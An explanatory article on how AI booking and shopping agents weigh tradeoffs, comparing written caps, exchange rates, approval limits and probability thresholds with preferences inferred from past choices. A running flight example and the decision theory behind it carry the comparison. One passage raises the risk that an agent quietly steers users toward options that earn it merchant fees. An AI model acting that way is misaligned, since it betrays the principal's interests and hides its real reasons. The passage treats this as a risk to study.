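# Explicit Tradeoff Rules and Inferred Preferences for AI Agents

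## What is the difference between writing a tradeoff down and leaving the agent to infer it?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. Giving the agent a task is called delegation. Most tasks worth delegating involve options that differ in several ways. Flights, for example, differ in price, duration, departure time and baggage allowance. The features the principal cares about are called attributes, and a tradeoff is how much of one attribute the principal would give up to get more of another.

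With an explicit tradeoff rule, the principal settles a tradeoff in advance by writing it into the agent's instructions as a number. If the instructions don't include one, the agent has to estimate how much of one thing the principal would give up for another, and that estimate is an inferred preference.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight to a conference and gives it three instructions: stay under $600, pay up to $40 for each hour of travel saved, and book without asking only if it is at least 90% sure the traveller would approve. The search turns up four flights.

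| Flight | Price | Travel time | Price plus $40 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $420 | 11 hours | $860 |
| B | $510 | 8 hours | $830 |
| C | $590 | 7 hours | $870 |
| D | $620 | 5 hours | $820 |

The last column adds $40 to the fare for each hour of travel, so the flight with the lowest total is best. Flight D has the lowest total but breaks the $600 limit, which leaves B. Flight B costs $90 more than A and saves three hours. That is $30 an hour, which is within the $40 the traveller agreed to pay. Flight C would save one more hour than B for another $80, which is more than she agreed to pay.

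Whether the agent now buys B or asks first depends on the 90% instruction, which reflects how bad an unwanted booking would be compared with an unnecessary question. Suppose B leaves at 5:50 in the morning. The instructions don't mention departure times, so the agent has to estimate, from whatever other information it has, how likely the traveller is to be happy with B. It books if its estimate is 95% and asks if its estimate is 75%. So even a principal who has written three numerical rules still relies on inference, because the agent cannot apply the 90% rule without it.

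### The forms a written rule can take

The three instructions are different kinds of rule, and two more kinds are common enough to need names.

- A cap is a number that an attribute must not exceed, whatever else the option has going for it. The $600 limit is a cap. A floor works the same way from below, as in "at least 90 minutes to change planes".
- An exchange rate is how much of one attribute the principal would give up for one unit of another, here $40 for an hour. A cap only sorts flights into allowed and forbidden. An exchange rate ranks them.
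- Strict priority puts the attributes in order and lets a lower one count only when options tie on the higher one. "Fastest first, then cheapest", with the $600 cap still in place, picks flight C and pays $80 for the last hour. Under that rule no saving in money, however large, makes up for a lost minute.
- An approval limit is a number above which the agent must stop and ask. "Check with me before spending more than $500" would hold up flight B until the traveller answered.
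- A probability threshold sets how sure the agent must be before it acts alone. The 90% is one.

Caps and approval limits are easy to confuse because people use the same words for both. "Stay under $600" might mean that the traveller cannot spend more, perhaps because her employer will not reimburse it, or it might mean that she wants to hear about anything more expensive first. If it is a cap, the agent discards flight D without telling her. If it is an approval limit, the agent tells her that for another $110, D would get her there three hours sooner than B, which is a good deal by her own exchange rate. The two readings can therefore lead to different bookings.

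An approval limit also needs more than a number. *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer for the advertising trade site PPC Land, breaks it into a measure, a limit and an escalation path. The measure is what the agent compares with the limit: the value of one transaction, a running total, a change against a plan, or a category of decision. The escalation path covers who receives the request, how that person proves their identity, and what happens if nobody replies. The flight instructions leave open whether the $600 includes a checked bag, and what the agent should do if the fare is rising while the traveller is asleep.

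Rijo describes an example from the documentation of the Ad Context Protocol, an open standard for agents that buy advertising. An agent runs a $50,000 campaign. It may move up to $5,000 between sellers without approval and spend up to $20,000 in one transaction. When it proposes spending $25,000 on television advertising, a second piece of software, the governance agent, flags the excess and passes the request to a person, who approves it on condition of weekly delivery reports. An audit record keeps the approval, the approver's name and the condition. The arrangement is modeled on the delegation-of-authority policies that companies have long applied to their staff, in which each role has a spending limit and larger requests go to someone more senior.

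A cap or an approval limit doesn't tell an agent how to choose among the options it allows. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes an imaginary family holiday with a $5,000 budget. The agent stays within the budget, but it books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. The wrong weekend is a mistake that no tradeoff rule would have prevented. With the hotel and the bags, however, the agent gave up something the family wanted, presumably for a lower price, and nobody had told it how much those things were worth to them. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who founded an AI company, wants the principal's instructions to record priorities, the tradeoffs the principal accepts and rejects, and when the agent should check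 back, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".

### The same trip with no numbers

Now suppose the traveller writes only "Book me a flight to the conference", and the same four flights come up. If the agent books A, it has in effect treated three hours of her time as worth less than $90. If it books D, it has valued the three hours that D saves over B at at least $110. Any choice among these flights puts some price on an hour of her time, even if the agent never explicitly considers that price.

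The agent can draw on three sources, the first of which is the traveller's past choices. If she once picked B from a list like this one, with D unavailable, and price and time were all she cared about, an hour is worth between $30 and $80 to her. Below $30 she would have taken A, and above $80, C. That range is too wide to settle this booking, because with D on sale and no $600 limit, B is the best flight only if an hour is worth less than about $37 to her, and D is the best above that.

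The agent can also draw on context. The conference may open at nine on Monday morning, her calendar may show a meeting the evening before, or she may have mentioned that her employer is paying. Each would change a sensible human assistant's guess about what an hour is worth on this trip, and none would appear in a record of her last ten bookings.

When past choices and context don't show what the principal prefers, the agent uses its defaults, which are the tradeoffs it makes without any information about those preferences. A traveller using a new agent for the first time may get choices based almost entirely on these defaults.

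The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) treats this kind of judgement as part of what separates agents from older automation, which follows predefined rules. An agent may decide from context when to act, when to seek confirmation and how to balance competing objectives, and it may use remembered preferences and past behaviour to do so. The report's illustrative agent, which handles personal shopping and finance, combines written rules with inference. It tracks the consumer's spending patterns and preferences, but it makes purchases only within constraints the consumer has defined, and it alerts the consumer before high-impact or irreversible decisions. Most practical designs will probably be similar, with the agent inferring preferences within written limits. Designers still have to decide how many of the tradeoffs within those limits to write down.

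### What each approach offers

The main advantage of a written rule is that the principal can predict what the agent will do. Anyone with the table can tell that the agent will choose B, and that cutting the $40 to $25 would switch it to A. This makes mistakes easy to correct. A traveller who keeps saving a little money but arriving tired knows which number to raise. If the agent had inferred her preferences, she could still complain, but she would have to trust it to interpret the complaint correctly.

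Other people can check a written rule too, though how easily depends on its form. To check the cap, they need only the receipt, which shows that the traveller paid $510, less than the $600 limit. To check the exchange rate, they would also need to know which other flights were on sale at the time. They can't tell from a single booking whether the agent respected the 90% threshold, because the traveller may dislike a booking even if the agent had good reason to be 90% sure she would approve. They would have to look at many bookings the agent made without asking and see whether she approved of at least nine in ten.

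Payment systems have started to build on the part that can be checked. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a specification that Google announced, has a checkout mandate, which secures what the agent is buying, and a linked payment mandate for paying for it. Both can serve as evidence in a dispute. Wagman accepts that such records are necessary but points out that a signature can establish only what the principal authorised, not that the agent read the principal's preferences correctly or acted in the principal's interest.

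The first argument for inference is that it saves the user effort. To rank every flight by a formula that covers seven attributes (such as price, duration, departure time, number of stops, baggage, refundability and airline), a user must specify at least six exchange rates, and more if the value of an hour depends on the time of day. Few people would do that to book one trip. *Agentic AI and consumers* lists saved time and reduced mental load among the main benefits that agents could bring, and argues that the work of comparing offers and switching providers falls hardest on households with little spare time or confidence. An agent that needed the exchange rates first would return part of that work to the user.

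Inference can also handle cases that nobody foresaw when writing the instructions. Suppose rail workers announce a strike that closes the train line from the airport to the conference. None of the traveller's three rules covers this. An agent with only the rules would book B and leave her at the airport, but an agent that understands she is trying to be in a particular room on Monday morning can take the strike into account.

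This flexibility makes the tradeoff hard to see. If an agent that knows only the $600 limit books the $590 flight, the traveller cannot easily tell whether it judged her to be in a hurry or whether someone is paying for the recommendation. The UK regulator calls this the risk that the agent is not a "faithful servant", and warns that consumers may find finely personalised steering harder to notice. Wagman has the same worry about any platform that starts earning fees or advertising money from merchants. A written exchange rate does not remove the incentive, but it lets the traveller check the booking and see that, at $40 an hour, flight C was the wrong choice, whatever the reason for it.

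### Limits that principals already set

Companies are now building these choices into products. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its always-on agents pay for purchases without seeing the user's card details. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), a Reuters story, the user reviews the items, total and card before approving each transaction, which amounts to an approval limit of zero. OpenAI expects users to delegate more later, within set spending limits, categories or time periods. Wagman thinks approval of every purchase won't last and shouldn't, arguing that an agent that needs it is only a faster checkout button.

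Visa and OpenAI announced a similar deal earlier, in June 2026, to connect Visa's payment tools to OpenAI's agents. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), the plan would let users set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements.

Practice varies in advertising, where agents already handle large budgets. Rijo reports that the open-source buying agent from IAB Tech Lab, an industry standards body, holds every booking for approval unless someone switches that setting off. Fluency, a firm that says it manages $3 billion a year in advertising spending, does not let language models execute purchases. It uses conventional software that follows the advertiser's rules.

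Nearly all of these settings are caps, category restrictions or approval limits, and none is an exchange rate. A traveller could enter her $600 on a settings page, but she would have to state her $40 an hour in the conversation. If she didn't think to mention it, the agent would have to infer it. The tradeoffs within the limits are therefore what current products leave most to the agent.

### Whose rule it is

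Some of the numbers that constrain an agent come from someone other than its principal. *Designing Loyalty*, an issue brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), notes that some agents pause for approval before each action while others run whole workflows unsupervised. It treats the difference as a design choice, which may be up to the developer, the business that deploys the agent, or the end user.

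The Ad Context Protocol contains both rules that the advertiser sets and rules that the protocol imposes. The advertiser picks the $20,000 transaction limit and can change it. But Rijo notes that the protocol requires human review for campaigns that involve housing, lending, employment or pharmaceuticals. An advertiser can downgrade that requirement only with a written reason, an approver's email address and an approval less than a day old.

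A flight-booking agent might likewise refuse to buy a ticket under a false name. That refusal follows the developer's safety rule, which the traveller cannot override by offering to pay more per hour saved. The $600, the $40 and the 90% are her own preferences, and she can change any of them for any reason. An agent that gets them wrong has failed her even if it has broken no one else's rules. The principal can choose between writing the number down and leaving the agent to infer it only for tradeoffs of this kind.

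## How does a threshold encode a tradeoff?

The traveller's 90% instruction sets a tradeoff between an unwanted booking and an unnecessary question. If we know how bad each would be for her, we can calculate the threshold. We can also work backwards from the threshold alone to how many times worse one is than the other.

### Deriving the 90%

Suppose a question takes up $20 worth of the traveller's attention. If the agent books a flight she would have approved anyway, and doesn't ask, she gains $20 compared with having to answer. If she would have refused the flight, she has to cancel and rebook, and ends up $180 worse off than if the agent had asked. Call the gain *G*, the loss *L*, and the agent's probability that she would approve *p*. Compared with asking, booking at once has an expected gain of

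*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

The agent should book when this is above zero, so when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in *p* gives *p* × (*G* + *L*) > *L*, and therefore

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

With these figures the threshold is 180/200, or 0.9. Booking without asking gains the traveller $10 on average at 95% confidence (0.95 × $20 − 0.05 × $180) and loses her $30 on average at 75%.

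If the agent is exactly 90% sure about each of ten bookings, asking about all ten means, on average, nine needless questions, which cost $180, and prevents one unwanted ticket, which saves $180. The two amounts are equal because 90% is the threshold.

Only the ratio of *L* to *G* matters, so an *L* of $18 and a *G* of $2 would also give 90%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about any choice between two actions when there are two possible states of the world. The four costs affect the choice only through a single number. A threshold *t* implies that *L* is *t*/(1 − *t*) times *G*, which is 4 times at 80%, 9 times at 90% and 99 times at 99%. A traveller who writes "99% sure" to be on the safe side has told the agent that one unwanted booking is as bad as 99 needless questions, which she may not believe.

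Elkan also warns that it is easy to measure different costs from different baselines. Here, *G* and *L* are both measured against what would have happened if the agent had asked. Suppose a flight she wants is worth $100 more to her than no booking. Using that $100 as the gain while keeping the $180 loss would mix the two baselines and give a threshold of 64%.

### The same formula in medicine and pattern recognition

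The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer reached this result for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. They first described the treatment threshold in 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is how much treatment helps a sick patient and *H* is how much it harms a healthy one. Multiplying top and bottom by *H* gives *H*/(*B* + *H*), the traveller's formula with different letters.

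De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed five studies of tuberculosis. The threshold calculated from harms and benefits was around 2–3%, yet most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. A threshold of 2.5% implies that treating a healthy person does 1/39 as much harm as treating a sick one does good, while a threshold of 25% implies 1/3. One explanation they offer is that doctors give more weight to a death they cause than to one they fail to prevent. If so, the higher threshold may accurately reflect their values. But people may also be bad at converting harms and benefits into probabilities in their heads. Readers can't tell from the stated threshold alone which explanation is right, which is a reason to write down the harms and benefits behind it as well.

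*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (C. K. Chow, 1970) gives a rule for a pattern-recognition system that may leave an item unclassified, or "reject" it. The penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and *c* for a rejection. The system should classify an item only if its probability of being right is above 1 − *c*. Compared with rejecting, a correct classification lowers the penalty by *c* and a wrong one raises it by 1 − *c*. These two amounts sum to 1, so this is the same threshold as before. An unwanted booking leaves the traveller $200 worse off than no booking (the $180, plus the $20 that a question would have cost her anyway), so *c* is 20/200, or 0.1.

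*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that applying Chow's rule requires only determining whether a probability is above the threshold. With *c* at 0.2, a system has to determine whether its probability of being correct is above 0.8, and it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. Likewise, a booking agent can act without a precise estimate of whether the traveller would approve, as long as it correctly determines whether the probability is above 90%.

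The rule assumes that a correct answer is the best outcome, a rejection the next best and an error the worst, as *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) sets out. If a question were worse for the traveller than an unwanted ticket, the agent should never ask.

The cost of a rejection is usually the hardest of these to estimate. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, extends Chow's rule to cases where costs vary by type of error and type of rejection, and observes that the application may supply the costs of errors but generally not those of rejections. The traveller could find out what it costs to change a ticket, but the $20 for her attention is a guess. If an unwanted booking is still $200 worse than no booking, valuing her attention at $10 raises the threshold to 95%, and valuing it at $40 lowers the threshold to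 80%.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

So far the agent has had two options, but it could also drop a flight without mentioning it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) covers the medical version, where the doctor can withhold treatment, treat at once, or run a test and follow the result. This gives two thresholds. The doctor should do nothing below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and run the test in between.

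Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied the same reasoning to software in 1999. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in the middle range, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment when it was high. The expected value of each option changes linearly with the probability, and the thresholds are the probabilities at which the best option changes. Users could enter values for the outcomes and have LookOut compute the two thresholds, or they could set the thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that users who set them directly are still implicitly assuming some set of values for the outcomes.

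The flight example works the same way. Measure everything from no booking at all, which counts as zero.

| | She wants the flight | She doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | $100 | −$200 |
| Ask first | $80 | −$20 |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 |

Asking beats doing nothing when 80*p* is greater than 20(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 20%. Booking still beats asking above 90%, so the agent should do nothing below 20%, ask between 20% and 90%, and book above 90%. The traveller's 90% threshold is correct only when the agent can ask. If the traveller is unreachable and the fare is about to expire, the agent should book whenever *p* is above two-thirds.

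Her answers may also be unreliable. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds for a test that makes errors, which also apply to a person who approves requests without reading them. Suppose the traveller taps "yes" to 30% of the flights she will later regret, but never refuses one she wants. The range in which asking is worthwhile then shrinks from 20–90% to about 50–86%. A higher cost per question also narrows the range. With perfectly reliable answers, it disappears once a question costs about $67, and the agent should book if it is more than two-thirds sure she wants the flight and otherwise do nothing.

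Horvitz also expected the thresholds to change with the user's circumstances. An unwanted interruption does more harm to someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more if the software fails to help, which lowers the threshold.

### What a wrong decision costs

The expected gain from booking unasked can be rewritten as (*G* + *L*) × (*p* − *t*), where *t* is the threshold. The cost of choosing the wrong side is therefore

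(*G* + *L*) × the distance between *p* and *t*

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this expression to score language models that must decide whether to answer a question. For the traveller, *G* + *L* is $200, so each percentage point below the threshold costs $2. An agent that books at 89% loses her $2 on average, and one that books at 50% loses her $80.

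A small error in the threshold does little harm, which helps anyone who has to pick one without knowing the exact costs. If the traveller writes 80% when she should have written 90%, the agent makes the wrong choice only when its estimate falls between the two, and even then the expected loss is at most $20. An agent that ignores the threshold can cause much larger losses.

The calculation is right only if the agent's probabilities are accurate, though. If she likes only 80% of the flights that the agent rates at 95%, booking one without asking loses $20 on average, although the agent expects a $10 gain. Adjusting the threshold would fix this error only by accident.

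A subtler mistake is to count the same consequence twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the medical formula fails when the outcome a treatment should prevent is also part of the disease's definition, because the outcome then enters both the probability and the values. A booking agent could make a similar mistake by lowering its estimate from 95% to 85% because wrongly buying a nonrefundable ticket would be expensive. The threshold already accounts for that expense, so the estimate should reflect only how likely she is to approve.

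### From exchange rates to value functions

The $40 an hour involves no probabilities, but it encodes a tradeoff in a similar way, as a ratio. It belongs to a value function, a formula that gives each option a score so that the principal prefers options with higher scores. In the simplest useful kind, each attribute contributes its own amount and the amounts add up:

*V* = *V*₁(price) + *V*₂(travel time) + *V*₃(departure time) + …

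This is an additive value function. If the traveller cares only about price and time, hers is *V* = −price − 40 × hours. Flight B scores −830, the negative of its total in the earlier table. Saving an hour raises the score by 40 and paying $40 more lowers it by 40, so she is indifferent about paying $40 more to save an hour. The exchange rate is the weight on hours divided by the weight on dollars, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The weights depend on the units, since $40 an hour is about 67 cents a minute. An agent therefore learns very little from "Time matters more to me than money" until someone specifies how much time and how much money.

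A fixed rate also gives every hour the same value, but the traveller might pay more to cut an hour from an 11-hour journey than from a six-hour one. *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences* (McGeachie, 2007) handles such cases by treating a statement like "an hour less travel is worth $50 on the ticket" as a constraint on the slopes of the value function. The exchange rate at any point, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution, is the slope with respect to time divided by the slope with respect to price. When this rate varies, one number describes the principal's tradeoff only near the options she had in mind when she wrote it.

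The additive form has a large practical advantage because the principal has to supply far fewer numbers. For seven yes-or-no attributes, an additive function needs 14 numbers, while a table with a separate value for every combination needs 128, according to Brafman and Domshlak's *Preference Handling*, a tutorial on how software can represent preferences.

An attribute is preferentially independent of the others if the principal ranks its values in the same order whatever fixed values the others take. Price usually qualifies, because most people prefer the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights. An additive function requires every group of attributes, not just each single attribute, to be preferentially independent of the rest.

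An additive function fails when the preference for one attribute depends on another. Brafman and Domshlak mention a passenger whose choice between an aisle and a window seat depends on the length and route of the flight. Suppose the passenger wants the aisle on long flights and the window on short ones. An additive function gives each seat type a fixed score, whatever the flight's duration. If the aisle's score is higher, an agent using the function will choose the aisle on short flights too. No choice of weights can fix this, so the agent will choose the wrong seat on either long or short flights.

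When attributes interact, as seat and flight length do, the remedy is to give each combination of them its own score and add that to the scores of the other attributes. In plain language, this is the conditional rule "aisle if the flight is over four hours, otherwise window". The difficulty is noticing which attributes interact.

### The price hidden in a cap

A cap contains no exchange rate, yet an agent that works under one still ends up trading money for time. The Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for optimisation under a constraint, gives the rate. Suppose the traveller asks for the fastest flight under $600, and write *T*(*P*) for the shortest travel time available at price *P*. Instead of forbidding prices above the cap, the method puts a charge λ on every dollar and looks for the flight that minimises

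*T*(*P*) + λ × *P*

with λ just high enough to keep the price at the cap. At that point one more dollar would save λ hours, so an hour costs 1/λ dollars. Now compare a traveller who writes an exchange rate of *r* dollars an hour. Her agent minimises *P* + *r* × *T*(*P*), which is the same problem if *r* = 1/λ. As long as each further hour saved costs more than the last, then, a cap leads to the same booking as some exchange rate. But the traveller chooses *r*, whereas λ depends on what the airlines happen to charge for flights near $600.

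Take the same route in a quiet week and a busy one.

| Week | Price | Travel time | Cost per hour saved over the next cheapest | Price plus $40 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | $450 | 10 hours | – | $850 |
| Quiet | $520 | 8 hours | $35 | $840 |
| Quiet | $590 | 7 hours | $70 | $870 |
| Quiet | $690 | 6 hours | $100 | $930 |
| Busy | $480 | 14 hours | – | $1,040 |
| Busy | $580 | 9 hours | $20 | $940 |
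| Busy | $640 | 7 hours | $30 | $920 |
| Busy | $760 | 5 hours | $60 | $960 |

In the quiet week, the agent follows the instruction "fastest under $600" and picks the $590 flight. It pays $70 to save the last hour and declines to pay another $100 to save one more, as it would for a traveller who valued her time at between $70 and $100 an hour. In the busy week, it follows the same instruction and picks the $580 flight, which fits a value of between $20 and $30 an hour. The value of an hour implied by her instruction has fallen by more than half, even though her preferences haven't changed.

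At $40 an hour, she would want the $520 flight in the quiet week and the $640 flight in the busy one. The cap makes her overspend in the quiet week and travel two hours longer than necessary in the busy one. No single cap would get both weeks right, because the quiet week needs a cap below $590 and the busy week needs one of at least $640.

Real lists of flights are less evenly spaced than this, so a price cap can lead to a booking that fits no single exchange rate between money and time. Among the original four flights, "fastest under $600" picks C, which costs $590 and takes seven hours. C beats B only if an hour is worth more than $80, and it beats D only if an hour is worth less than $15, so no single value of time makes C the best choice.

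A cap is still appropriate when it reflects a real constraint. If the traveller's employer won't reimburse more than $600, she should write that limit down along with the $40. She can then use the multiplier to see what the limit costs her. In the quiet week it costs nothing, because the flight she wants is under $600. In the busy week she has to take the $580 flight instead of the $640 one, which leaves her $20 worse off by her own exchange rate. Knowing this, she could decide whether to ask her employer for an exception.

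### Which rules carry a complete tradeoff

A rule specifies a complete tradeoff if an agent can use it to rank any two options that differ in the attributes it covers, without guessing anything more about what the principal wants. An exchange rate does this for two attributes, over the range where the rate holds. An additive value function with all its weights does it for every attribute in the formula, if the independence condition holds. Neither accounts for risk, because both rank flights whose features are known and don't specify how sure the agent must be before it buys one.

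Strict priority is also complete, since "fastest first, then cheapest" ranks every pair of flights. But it implies that saving a minute is worth paying any increase in fare, and few travellers who write the rule can mean that.

A probability threshold fully describes the tradeoff between two kinds of mistake as long as the ratio of their costs stays the same. The ratio may stay the same for one traveller who books similar trips, but it varies between card payments because a fraudulent purchase costs the bank the amount of the purchase. Under Elkan's illustrative costs for approving and refusing payments, the bank should approve a $50 payment if it is at least 77% sure that the payment is legitimate, but it should approve a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96% sure.

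An approval limit, by contrast, fixes an amount and leaves the probability of an unwanted purchase unstated. Suppose asking for approval costs $20 and an unwanted purchase wastes its whole price. If 4% of the agent's purchases are unwanted, buying a $500 item without asking has an expected cost of $20, the same as asking, so the right limit is $500. If the agent improves until only 2% are unwanted, the right limit is $1,000. An approval limit therefore encodes only part of the tradeoff, because the right amount also depends on how often the agent is wrong.

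A cap specifies the least about a tradeoff. "Stay under $600" doesn't settle whether the agent should choose the fastest or the cheapest permitted flight. Once the traveller adds "fastest", the agent can choose, but its choice implies a price per hour saved that she never set and that may be different next week.

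## How does an agent work out a tradeoff that nobody wrote down?

If the traveller never writes down her $40 an hour, her agent can try to estimate it from flights she has chosen before. Economists have estimated human buyers' tradeoffs this way since the 1970s, mainly using a formula called the logit choice model. Researchers now use the same formula to measure the tradeoffs that language models make on their own.

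### Fitting an exchange rate to past choices

The logit model scores each flight with an additive value function, here called a utility, whose weights are unknown:

*U* = −*b* × price − *c* × hours

The weights *b* and *c* are positive numbers called coefficients. People don't always take the option with the higher utility, because they get distracted or care about something missing from the data. The model allows for this by making the choice partly random. The probability that the traveller picks flight X over flight Y is

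1 / (1 + e^−(*U*ₓ − *U*ᵧ))

which is 50% when the two utilities are equal and approaches 100% as X pulls ahead.

To fit the model, the agent needs the price and travel time of both the flights she bought and the flights she turned down, so receipts aren't enough. Software then searches for the values of *b* and *c* that make her recorded choices most probable.

Suppose the record holds 20 choices between a slow flight and one that is two hours faster. In ten of them the faster flight cost $50 more, and she took it eight times. In the other ten it cost $110 more, and she took it twice. This case is simple enough to solve by hand. A probability of 80% requires a utility gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386, and a probability of 20% requires a gap of −1.386, so

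2*c* − 50*b* = 1.386

2*c* − 110*b* = −1.386

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 60*b* = 2.773, so *b* is 0.0462 per dollar and *c* is 1.848 per hour. The ratio *c*/*b* is 40, so her choices imply that an hour is worth $40 to her.

The coefficients mean little separately because their size depends on how consistently she chooses. Suppose a colleague saw the same flights and took the faster one six times out of ten at $50 and four times out of ten at $110. His coefficients are less than a third the size of hers, but their ratio is also $40 an hour. His erratic choices make the estimate less certain, with a standard error of about $17, compared with about $6 for her. Even with her 20 choices, the agent can't tell whether she would prefer flight D to flight B, since the tipping point is about $37 an hour.

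The fitted model also predicts choices she hasn't made yet. With flight D ruled out by the $600 cap, it gives her a 71% chance of picking B, 18% of picking A and 11% of picking C. Her chance of picking B isn't quite the same as her chance of approving it, but an agent with no better estimate should ask her, because 71% is below the 90% in the rule.

This estimate depends on having the right attributes in the formula. If the faster flights in her record also tended to leave later in the morning and the formula omits departure time, part of the $40 is what she paid to avoid an early start, and the agent will overpay for a fast flight at dawn.

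### Learning from sequences of actions

Some choices make sense only as part of a plan. If the traveller looks at a $510 fare and closes the page, a model that treats each choice separately would count that as a refusal, when she may be waiting for the price to drop.

An agent can work out an unwritten tradeoff through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and a program learns behaviour that earns as much of it as possible over time. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the world as a set of states, with the actions available in each and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. If a person behaves optimally, the action she takes in any state must lead to at least as much expected future reward as every alternative. Each comparison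 with an alternative therefore gives an inequality that her reward must satisfy.

Suppose it is the day before sales close, and past fares suggest a 60% chance that the price will fall by $30 overnight and a 40% chance that it will rise by $30. Waiting saves $6 on average. If she waits, she would pay at most $6 to avoid a night without a ticket, and if she buys now, she would pay at least $6.

Too many rewards satisfy the inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, because it makes every plan optimal. Early methods chose the reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. A later approach, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, applies the logit model to whole plans instead of flights. It assumes that people choose a sequence of actions with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value.

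### Different preferences, same behaviour

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision. More varied evidence removes some of it. A traveller who always pays $20 to save an hour has shown only that an hour is worth at least $20 to her, and offering to save her an hour for $60 would narrow the range.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify a worse problem, which may remain however much behaviour the agent observes. What a person does depends on what she wants and on how she turns wants into actions, including her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call the process of turning wants into actions the planner. The agent sees only the behaviour that preferences and planner produce together, and for any preferences, some planner would produce the same behaviour.

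Suppose the traveller books flight A when she could have booked flight B, which was faster and cost $30 more for each hour saved. Perhaps she values an hour at less than $30. Perhaps she values it at $40 and misread the arrival time. Or perhaps she wants slow, expensive flights but usually fails to choose them. The data can't rule out this last explanation, even though it seems implausible. If we reverse the signs of both coefficients in the logit model and assume that she tends to pick the option with the lower utility, the model makes exactly the same predictions for every list of flights.

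Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the preferences and the planner. The reversed explanation is about as short as the original, since it only adds two minus signs. Some of the shortest explanations are useless, such as "she has no preferences and just does what she does". A realistic account has to be longer because it must specify how strongly each bias affects her. For instance, anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

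Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results about the reversed and useless explanations for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that a realistic explanation is more complex, and support this with informal arguments.

The agent may not need to know the true preferences. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows that an algorithm can perform nearly as well as an expert, by the expert's own standard, without identifying that standard. This is good enough for an agent that only has to book the way the traveller books. But if she keeps buying nonrefundable tickets because she underestimates how often her plans change, the agent will keep buying them too.

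The other reply is to add assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann recommend. People judge each other's preferences and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. For a booking agent, the assumption that nobody wants to pay more for an identical flight is enough to rule out the reversed explanation.

The randomness in the logit model is also a strong assumption of this kind, because it treats mistakes as noise when many are systematic. If the traveller always overlooks baggage fees, the model will estimate that she doesn't mind paying them, with more confidence after each booking. Some researchers therefore build particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into the model and estimate them together with the preferences. This works only for the biases they thought to include. So even when the principal writes no rules, inference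 depends on assumptions somebody else chose.

### Keeping the agent uncertain

An agent that knows it might be wrong about what the traveller wants can do better than one that commits to a single estimate. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which many researchers now call an assistance game. The person and the agent receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The agent starts with probabilities for what she might want, updates them as she acts or speaks, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

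Suppose the agent thinks an hour is equally likely to be worth $25 or $50 to the traveller, and there is no price cap. Flight A is the best of the four at $25 an hour, and flight D is the best at $50. If the agent has to guess, it should book D, which is $50 worse than A in the first case and the best choice in the second, for an average loss of $25. If answering a question would take attention she values at $20, the agent should ask. If her earlier bookings had made the agent 80% sure of the $50 figure, the average loss from booking D would be only $10, and it should book D without asking.

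The traveller also has a reason to help the agent learn, since she gains when it understands her. She might say that the layover was the problem when she rejects a flight, instead of rejecting it silently. But an assistance game doesn't solve the identifiability problem. The agent's updates still rely on a model of how her behaviour reflects her preferences, and if that model is wrong, the agent can become confident in the wrong number and stop asking.

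### What language models pick up from history and conversation

An agent built on a language model usually reads old conversations and purchase logs, perhaps asks a few questions, and then chooses without fitting any coefficients. Several benchmarks test how well this works, mostly with simulated users whose preferences the researchers know.

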